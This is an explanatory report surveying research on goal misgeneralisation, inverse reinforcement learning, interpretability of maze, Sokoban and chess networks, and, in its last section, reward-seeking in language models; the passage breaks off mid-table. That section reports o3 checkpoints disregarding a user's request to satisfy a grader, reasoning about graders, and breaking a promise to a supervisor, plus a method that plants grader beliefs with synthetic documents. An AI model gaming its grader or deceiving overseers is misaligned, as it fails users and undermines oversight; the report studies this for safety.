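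Langosco and colleagues found similar results in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. This test resembles the choice between the blue berry and the red stone, and its result suggests that colour mattered more than shape.

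Such percentages should be accompanied by a test of the agent's competence. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object doesn't by itself show that the agent was looking for it. A strong preference for one object over many trials is better evidence, if both objects are equally easy to reach.

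In the keys-and-chests game, the agent seems to have learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The experimenters then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in a corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

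*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar effect with protection from danger. An agent gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points themselves. One version trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they stopped pursuing shields once the monsters were gone. An agent can evidently learn a protective habit under constant threat and keep it after the threat has passed, which is a reason for caution about inferring a survival goal from self-protective behaviour.

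In another of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each mistake. During training, it often had an expert partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The experimenters then substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the reward it was losing.

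The agent kept following its partner, though an agent guided by its beliefs about reward should have stopped. This is good evidence that an agent can receive its reward as an observation and still not seek it. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because the partner was always right while this agent was learning to follow. The agent may therefore never have had a chance to learn that a loss of reward means the partner is wrong, whereas the colour-switching forager had every reason to learn what its counter meant.

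Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show misgeneralisation, and they say such examples reveal little about how often it happens in practice. A follow-up experiment found that misgeneralisation isn't inevitable even when the coin never moves in training. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent using an algorithm for extrapolating concepts kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward there, and it generalised correctly to the coin. Its designers had built the algorithm for this purpose, so the result doesn't show what ordinary training would do.

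### Training on the cases that separate goals

If 2% of levels can change what a CoinRun agent pursues, trainers could try to find such levels systematically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a method that does this. It relies on *regret*, the gap between the best return anyone could get in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

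regret = best possible return − agent's return

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the red-seeking forager scores 1 on ordinary grids and 0 on the 1% of grids that have blue berries and red stones. Its average is then 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could leave it as it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if levels that separate two goals are rare enough, an agent that pursues the wrong one can still count as nearly optimal.

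*Minimax-regret* training adds an adversary that chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest. For the red-seeking forager, it would choose grids with only blue berries and red stones, where the forager's regret is 1. To reduce its worst-case regret to 0.01, the forager would have to do well on every kind of grid the adversary can choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an agent will be within 0.01 of the best possible return under any mixture of those grids. The adversary selects for high regret rather than low scores because it could otherwise choose grids with no reachable berries, from which the forager would learn nothing.

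Experiments in three grid worlds tested the idea. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal unless the levels that separated the two goals made up about 10% of training levels in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. Regret-based methods usually needed a smaller share. The best version did well in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible return, which is rarely available outside such simple worlds. When the same method instead estimated that return from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests world.

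The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can produce, and it requires the reward to be correct in the unusual ones. It does not show whether the agent seeks reward. An agent that seeks food and one that seeks reward would both have zero regret on every grid where berries are the only source of food and the only source of reward.

### What a training history predicts

Most of these experiments trained an agent for one goal and tested it in a few new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger study of whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue. Their agents learned to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and most then trained with a different object. The main analysis tested each of 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some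 of the objects had colours or shapes that the agent had never seen.

The agents' choices could easily have been inconsistent, since nothing in training had required them to choose between objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

For example, an agent that chooses crosses over rings 73% of the time and rings over diamonds 73% of the time should choose crosses over diamonds 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

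Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The two studies used different networks and objects, so neither result is a general rule about what agents notice. Crosses influenced the choices most. Black influenced them least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue object and then on a red cross still preferred blue objects, although blue had played no part in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new features.

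Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that gives each feature a value and treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Each stage of training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn, they start at 0, and the fixed level is 1. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it already has a value of 0.5, so training only has to add another 0.5:

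| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After further training on the red ring | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| After training on the red ring alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

An agent trained in both stages would value a red cross at 1.25 and a red ring at 1, so it would prefer its old goal to the one it had just been trained on. In the real model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one can affect the value of another.

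The full model used 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents (the original 108 and others that had trained with distracting objects in the maze). It predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version that considered only the last stage of training. When Brown and Young excluded the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figures were 79.0% and 71.7%. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model.

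Anyone predicting what an agent will pursue should therefore look at everything it trained on, not just its latest reward. But consistent choices don't require much of a goal, because two reflexes, one towards red and one towards crosses, would also produce them if their strengths added up. The study used one kind of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze. Every goal in the maze was an object to walk to, so the results can't distinguish an agent that pursues food from one that pursues survival or reward.

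### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to recover the reward function an agent is optimising from its observed behaviour, and found that many different reward functions usually make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

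Testing the agent in more environments eliminates many of these candidates, as it does for the forager, but only if we assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour, well or badly. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The forager may like berries and be good at getting them, or it may hate berries and be so bad at avoiding them that it keeps eating them. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, so no further behavioural test can distinguish them.

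Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject the second account for being needlessly complicated. A program for the berry-hater needs only two more minus signs than a program for the berry-lover, one in front of the reward and one in the planner. Some absurd accounts are even simpler, such as a forager that wants nothing and has a planner that produces its usual moves regardless. Choosing the sensible account requires an assumption about how rational the agent is, which observation alone can't supply.

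This is a serious obstacle to working out what people value, because people make systematic mistakes. It is less serious for learned goals, because the definition covers only outcomes that a policy brings about. A forager that always eats berries despite obstacles has eating berries as a goal, even if someone claims that it secretly hates them. Incompetence can still make individual tests ambiguous, because a forager that goes past a charger without using it may not want energy, may not know what a charger does, or may be unable to reach it.

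Researchers can also measure how strongly behaviour points to a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* does this by checking how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it has the goal, to some degree of competence, than by guessing at random. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives each move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, and a random guess gives it 0.5. With natural logarithms, the mouse's score is

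0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its choices are just as predictable. Likewise, a forager that always chose the red stone over the blue berry would get the maximum score for both reaching stones and reaching berries. The paper suggests making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance, which would mark the berry score as avoidance. But the forager could still be either seeking stones or avoiding blue berries. Adding an empty third path would distinguish these two goals, because a forager that only wanted to avoid the berry would have no reason to choose the stone over the empty path.

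The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher thinks to measure. If the outcome is "makes exactly the moves it makes", any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. An agent that is strongly directed at something nobody measured will get a misleadingly low score.

### Wrong goal or no goal

An agent that runs past the coin hasn't learned to seek coins. It may have learned to seek something else, such as the end of the level, or it may only have a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. Shah and colleagues, who use a looser definition of a goal than this report does, would count it as having a goal in either case. They require only that its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, and don't require an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue it.

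Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, so that an agent seeking the wall could stop there while one that was merely moving right could carry on. The agent carried on through the wall all 114 times that it reached it. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. Because an agent guided by those estimates would have stayed at the wall or come back, the result is further evidence that this agent wasn't seeking reward. It also weakens the idea that the agent was trying to reach a particular place.

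They also used the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares explaining behaviour as an agent's with explaining it as a device's. They tested it on paths they had generated on a small grid to imitate two kinds of failure, having the wrong goal and having no goal. The method gave a 99.99% probability of an agent for a path that led efficiently to the wrong place, but only about 7% for a memorised route that broke down when the starting point moved. It can therefore separate a wrong goal from no goal in clear cases, but they didn't apply it to the CoinRun agent itself.

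A detour would be a better test of that agent. Suppose a wall too high to jump blocks the way to the right, and the only way past it is a tunnel whose entrance is a short way back to the left. If the agent keeps jumping at the wall, moving right is probably a habit. If it turns back, takes the tunnel and then continues to the right, it is pursuing an outcome by a means that conflicts with the habit. The entrance would have to be visible from the wall, because the network has no memory of earlier frames. The experimenters should also give a copy of the agent a little extra training with a coin beyond the tunnel. If the copy quickly learned the route, they could rule out that the original was unable to follow it.

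The maze agent that headed for the top right corner has already faced a similar test. The walls differed from maze to maze, and the way to the corner often led left or down first, so a habit of moving up and right would have left it stuck in dead ends. Its behaviour is stronger evidence of a learned goal than the CoinRun agent's, though the goal would be to reach the corner, not the cheese. Researchers have since examined the internals of a maze-solving network to find out what determines its moves.

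## Evidence from inside trained networks

A network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between observing a scene and acting. Unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training, activations change with every scene. Researchers can record them, overwrite some, and watch what the agent does next.

Evidence from inside a network can help where behaviour is ambiguous. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent with a goal other than the one its designers intended might still behave as they wish as long as this is useful to it.

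### What would count as evidence

High activations wherever there is a berry are little evidence by themselves that the forager has a goal, since a camera also records where the berries are. Evidence of a goal would be a representation of an outcome, such as reaching a particular square, that causes the forager's actions. Editing the representation to mark a different square should make the forager walk to that square, going around any walls in the way. If two routes led there, the network should use the representation to choose between them. A reflex to step left when red is on the left would pass only the causal part of this test, because editing its "red on the left" signal would make the forager step left but wouldn't send it anywhere in particular.

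A representation of reward or value is different. Many model-free methods subtract the critic's estimate V from the return G in the policy-gradient update:

θ ← θ + α [G − V] ∇log π(a)

If stepping onto a berry brings a return of 1 and the critic had predicted 0.9, the step becomes more likely by about a tenth as much as it would have without the critic. The critic's prediction, V, affects the forager's behavior only through the learning algorithm, as reward does. After training, deleting the part of the network that outputs V would not change the forager's moves. Finding an accurate estimate of future reward in the network therefore doesn't show that the policy has reward as a goal. The estimate would be relevant if the policy used it to choose moves, as AlphaZero's search does, so that raising the estimate for one square made the agent more likely to move there.

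Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set a stricter standard. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. *Learned optimisation*, or mesa-optimisation, occurs when a learning algorithm produces a network that is itself an optimiser. The learning algorithm's base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually expected return, may differ from the network's own objective, called the mesa-objective.

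Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as an example of a system that isn't an optimiser. It keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the searching for a way to do so. Because their definition depends on whether the system itself searches, behaviour alone can't show that a system is an optimiser. A learned goal, as defined in this report, requires less, because a policy could reach an outcome by varied means without comparing plans. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

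### Redirecting a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese it was rewarded for reaching was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

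Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the split to the cheese, predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the model accounted for walking distance. A planner's choice should depend only on walking distance, so cheese probably attracts this network partly by being close in the image.

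Mini and colleagues next looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. They moved the cheese around and looked at pictures of the channels. In 11 channels, the high activations moved with the cheese.

To check that these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the split changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying information about the cheese's location, though they seem to carry a little other information too. It isn't surprising that the 40% figure is well below 100%, because the new location will often call for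 the same move as the old one.

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5. That is one number out of 32,768, but the network often walked to the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. To measure the effect, they took the probability of each correct move on the direct path to a square and calculated the geometric mean:

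(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The researchers removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. On a ten-step path, these probabilities would give a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance, respectively, of reaching the target without a wasted move. These chances are low partly because they exclude runs in which the agent takes a wrong step, corrects it and still arrives. It was also easier to steer the network to squares near its usual path towards the top right than to squares far from it.

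Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. The edits were also crude, since real cheese doesn't produce a single large number in a channel, and this may explain some of the gap.

"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" also describes a "cheese vector", computed by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the network to that corner, but subtracting it had no effect. The two edits could be applied together without interfering with each other.

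Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as a representation of a goal, but the edits could equally be changing what the network perceives, because an agent that wants cheese will go wherever it mistakenly sees some. Consistent with this, subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Still, the network found a route through the maze to wherever the edit pointed, which a simple reflex couldn't do. The study can't show how the network chooses among different ways of reaching a goal, because the mazes have no loops and so have only one direct path to each square.

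### Plans in a Sokoban player

The puzzle game Sokoban offers more choice. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls, and can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game by a model-free method, with no model of the game built into its network. The network has three layers, each of which runs three times before every move.

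Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They looked for plans with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. Given only the activations at a square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, if it ever did, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than similar probes that were given the board itself, so the network, not the probes, had computed much of this information.

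When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once over the network's internal steps, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This resembles *bidirectional search*, a standard planning method that works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet. On some boards, the agent replaces a short route blocked by a wall with a longer one, or switches a box to a different target. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms them, because it consists mainly of such examples.

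If the network is refining a plan, it should benefit from more time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra internal steps. Over those steps, the plans that the probes read from the network became steadily more accurate. The researchers also tested versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Extra time began to help the agent solve more puzzles at about the point in training when the probes could read its plans well.

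They then changed the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. On the squares of the short route, they added the activation pattern that the probe associated with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that led along it. They compared this with adding random patterns of similar size:

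| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns also sent the agent the long way quite often, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the short route. But the difference is large, especially in the third layer. An edit counted as a success only if the agent also solved the puzzle. In those cases the agent took a worse route and still reached the same outcome, which comes close to meeting the definition of a learned goal.

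### How the plans form

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own agent of the same design and tested it on harder levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Edits based on the probe changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when counting any new direction but not pushes that obviously ruined the puzzle. Edits to the agent's own planned path worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the looser measure. Bush and colleagues' high success rates for walking routes therefore depend partly on their simple, specially made levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad plan on the agent, it usually made a better one and followed it.

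This agent also sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, though it lost 0.1 reward with every step. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues think training favoured circling because it gives the network time to plan before an irreversible push. Circling loses a little reward but gives the agent a better chance of finishing, so training would favour it whether or not the agent had any concept of reward.

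They reported, with low confidence, that the network did not compare complete plans by their value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with several of the same authors, analyzed the network in more detail and found that its plans could be read without probes. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, a high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction.

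The network starts by marking squares next to the boxes and targets. At each internal step, its weights extend these marks into longer paths. If a path runs into a wall, a negative activation spreads back along it and erases the last few moves, which lets another route take over. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Wiping the 59 channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a level four times as wide as any it had trained on.

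The plans don't simply mirror the reward. Longer routes earn less because each step subtracts 0.1, but the activations along a path don't reflect its length. The agent prefers short routes because they link box and target sooner and so are chosen over competing routes. By exploiting this, the team could make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The critic probably estimates value by counting the active squares in the plan. If so, the value estimate depends on the plan rather than the other way around.

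The 2025 paper concludes that this network is a learned optimiser that acts as an agent. That seems right on a loose reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the network generates rival routes and selects among them. It is less clear on a strict reading, because although the weights favour routes that end at targets, nobody has found a separate objective in the network that scores each complete plan.

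AI systems have since partly repeated the original study. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents the trained Sokoban player and asked whether it plans, without giving them the answer or web access. Du and Chung had divided the study into 11 findings, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. The agents did best at finding plans with probes and worse at changing the plans, and they missed the bidirectional planning. The 2025 study may have been in the agents' training data, though other AI research systems recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

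### Good moves that a chess network doesn't play

Chess networks show that a network can work out how to reach an outcome and still do something else. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that in some positions the network looks ahead even without the search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. Unlike the Sokoban agent, which had only its reward to learn from, this network was trained to predict which moves the search would prefer, so it had a planner to imitate.

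In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles with one clearly winning move, an intermediate layer favoured that move but the final output was a different one. The network still looked ahead in these positions, since it represented the later moves of the winning line and those representations affected its output. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and the network tended to play a quieter move. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

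The network also outputs an estimate of who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the policy chose, so the policy wasn't following it. Anyone who found the estimate and concluded that the policy was trying to maximise it would have been wrong about thousands of positions. The full chess program does use the estimate in its search.

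A similar gap appears in language models trained by reinforcement learning to play a board game. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), probes could perfectly separate boards that can arise in legal play from boards that can't, yet the models kept playing from the impossible boards as if they were legal. A probe can therefore find information that the policy doesn't use, so edits are better evidence than probes alone. Even a probe that finds a plan may mix in irrelevant activations. In Sokoban, directly editing the channels for the agent's own path worked in 53.2% of cases, while edits based on the earlier probe worked in 20.7%.

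### Why capable agents must contain a model of their world

Planning requires some knowledge of what actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have this knowledge, however it was trained. The theorem covers agents that receive a goal as input, as the XLand agent does. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

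The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules don't change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random.
- For every goal up to depth n, where n is more than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose the forager accepts instructions and a step north from an icy square succeeds with probability 0.8. The experimenter lets it choose between two goals. It can turn left now and then have at most k of its next 100 attempts at that step succeed, or turn right now and then have more than k succeed. A competent forager turns right if k is 70 and left if k is 90, and it switches when k reaches 80. The value of k at which it switches therefore reveals the probability,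 and the experimenter can repeat this for every action in every state.

If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.8 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. At a depth of 10,001, the bound for the less successful agent falls to 0.008. An agent that can handle very long sequences must therefore encode an accurate model even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is good only at goals for the next step need not encode any of these probabilities.

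They also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the model recovered from their choices was still accurate on average. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. This version also requires agents to be good at fewer goals.

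The theorem assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. This fails when a forager dies or a Sokoban player gets a box stuck in a corner, unless restarting counts as part of the environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that a risk of death could push agents towards a world model, because they would have to succeed at the first attempt. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it for worlds where death is permanent.

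As Richens and colleagues say, the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. The theorem also doesn't explain where goals come from, because the experimenter supplies them. Nor does it cover an ordinary foraging agent, which has never had to follow instructions.

### Mistaken maps

The method in the theorem recovers how the world really works, but knowing how the agent represents the world is more useful for explaining its mistakes. Arghal and colleagues studied this representation in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved around a text version of a grid towards a goal square. They trained probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's activations. The maps were blurry, but they roughly preserved the positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with the maps.

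Such maps could make the charger test less ambiguous by showing whether a forager that walked past the charger had registered its presence. But a map doesn't explain every departure from the goal. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The model may have learned to pursue keys from human text, in which they are usually worth having.

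### What a plan leaves open

The networks that researchers understand best are small. The Sokoban player has about 1.3 million parameters, and its layers are laid out like the board, so researchers have a natural place to look for each square's part in the plan. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design and in a network that plays a simple version of Pac-Man. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

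Inspecting the network doesn't remove the need to vary the environment either. If the forager's plans were built backwards from berries, we would still need a blue berry or a red stone to find out whether the network had marked berries as food or as red things. The counter would be easier to check, because if editing the network's record of it never changed a plan, the forager probably wouldn't be seeking reward. Brown and Young's maze agents would also be worth inspecting. The feature values that predicted their choices came from fitting a model to behaviour, and nobody knows whether the networks contain anything that corresponds to those values.

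A plan connects means to an end, so it is good evidence that an agent has a goal, but it doesn't show that the goal is the agent's own. The Sokoban player's paths lead to the targets its designers rewarded, but the same rewards from any other source would have produced the same weights.

None of these networks learned under survival pressure. The simulated four-legged animals would be good to study because their preferences for red and blue food change with their needs. Researchers could look for activations that represent a shortage of the blue nutrient, then edit them to signal a shortage while the animal was well fed. If the animal crossed the enclosure to the blue balls and stopped eating once the edit ended, the represented shortage would be guiding its behaviour. Giving it a new source of the same nutrient would show whether it was trying to correct the shortage or only responding to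 blue balls.

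## Language models and the pursuit of reward

The forager starts training with random parameters, so it would have to discover that its reward exists before it could care about it. Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text, including textbooks on reinforcement learning, advice on passing exams and accounts of how companies train language models. It then practises many kinds of task in *sandboxes*, closed-off computer environments where it can write and run programs. An automated *grader*, such as a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether other code works), scores each attempt, and the score serves as the reward.

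Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, which removes one of the main obstacles to reward-seeking. Training can't reinforce thoughts about reward in an agent that never has any, just as it could not teach the forager to press a hidden switch that it never pressed. But a language model may reason about what the grader checks during its first coding task. Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target, partly on the grounds that agents form their main goals before they know about reward. Turner has since given up that part of the argument for language models because they already have the concept.

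Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of this reasoning is about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from late in the training of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request revealed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. The example is hand-picked, but two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts from tests designed to bring out reward-seeking.

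A model can also take its grader into account without writing anything about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 behaved differently and earned less reward in training when Anthropic edited the model's activations to counteract its representation of the grader. Written reasoning is also ambiguous. As Turner points out, a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

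### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what the developers intend behaves just like one that does what the grader rewards. To tell them apart, researchers need a case where the developers' intent and the reward conflict, as they do with the blue berry and the red stone. Writing in the prompt that the grader prefers something odd may not work, because a capable model may not believe it or may treat it as a test. One model that Højmark and colleagues tested this way decided to side with users because it thought the graders would reward that.

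They therefore used further training to change the models' beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, from a fictional world in which some claim was true. They then trained the model under study to predict these documents. In one such world, OpenAI's graders favour *list comprehensions*, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, over the longer *for-loops* that do the same job. The documents describe this preference but never show a model acting on it, so the model under study has no example to copy.

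If the model then wrote more list comprehensions, it still might not be seeking reward, because it could have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem with a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. The model learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must favour them too.

They dealt with this by teaching opposite preferences together. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want for-loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half of them about each party. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, then

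gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader more than with users. A model that ignored both would have a gap of 0, as would one that gave them equal weight. Because a rate near 0% can't fall much and a rate near 100% can't rise much, Højmark and colleagues usually compare log-odds, ln[R / (1 − R)], instead of rates.

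To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it suggested that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They point out that this version had learned its role least well and that the original model already favoured the grader. This explanation is plausible, but it is also a reason not to read much into small differences in the results.

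### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four *checkpoints* of o3, copies saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints come from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training, so they are not the o3 that the public used. The researchers compared four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) in pairs, on three harmless features of coding style. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

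Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. If the late checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some others.

Quotation marks and loops matter little to anyone, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then has to break the promise to complete its assignment. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

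| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
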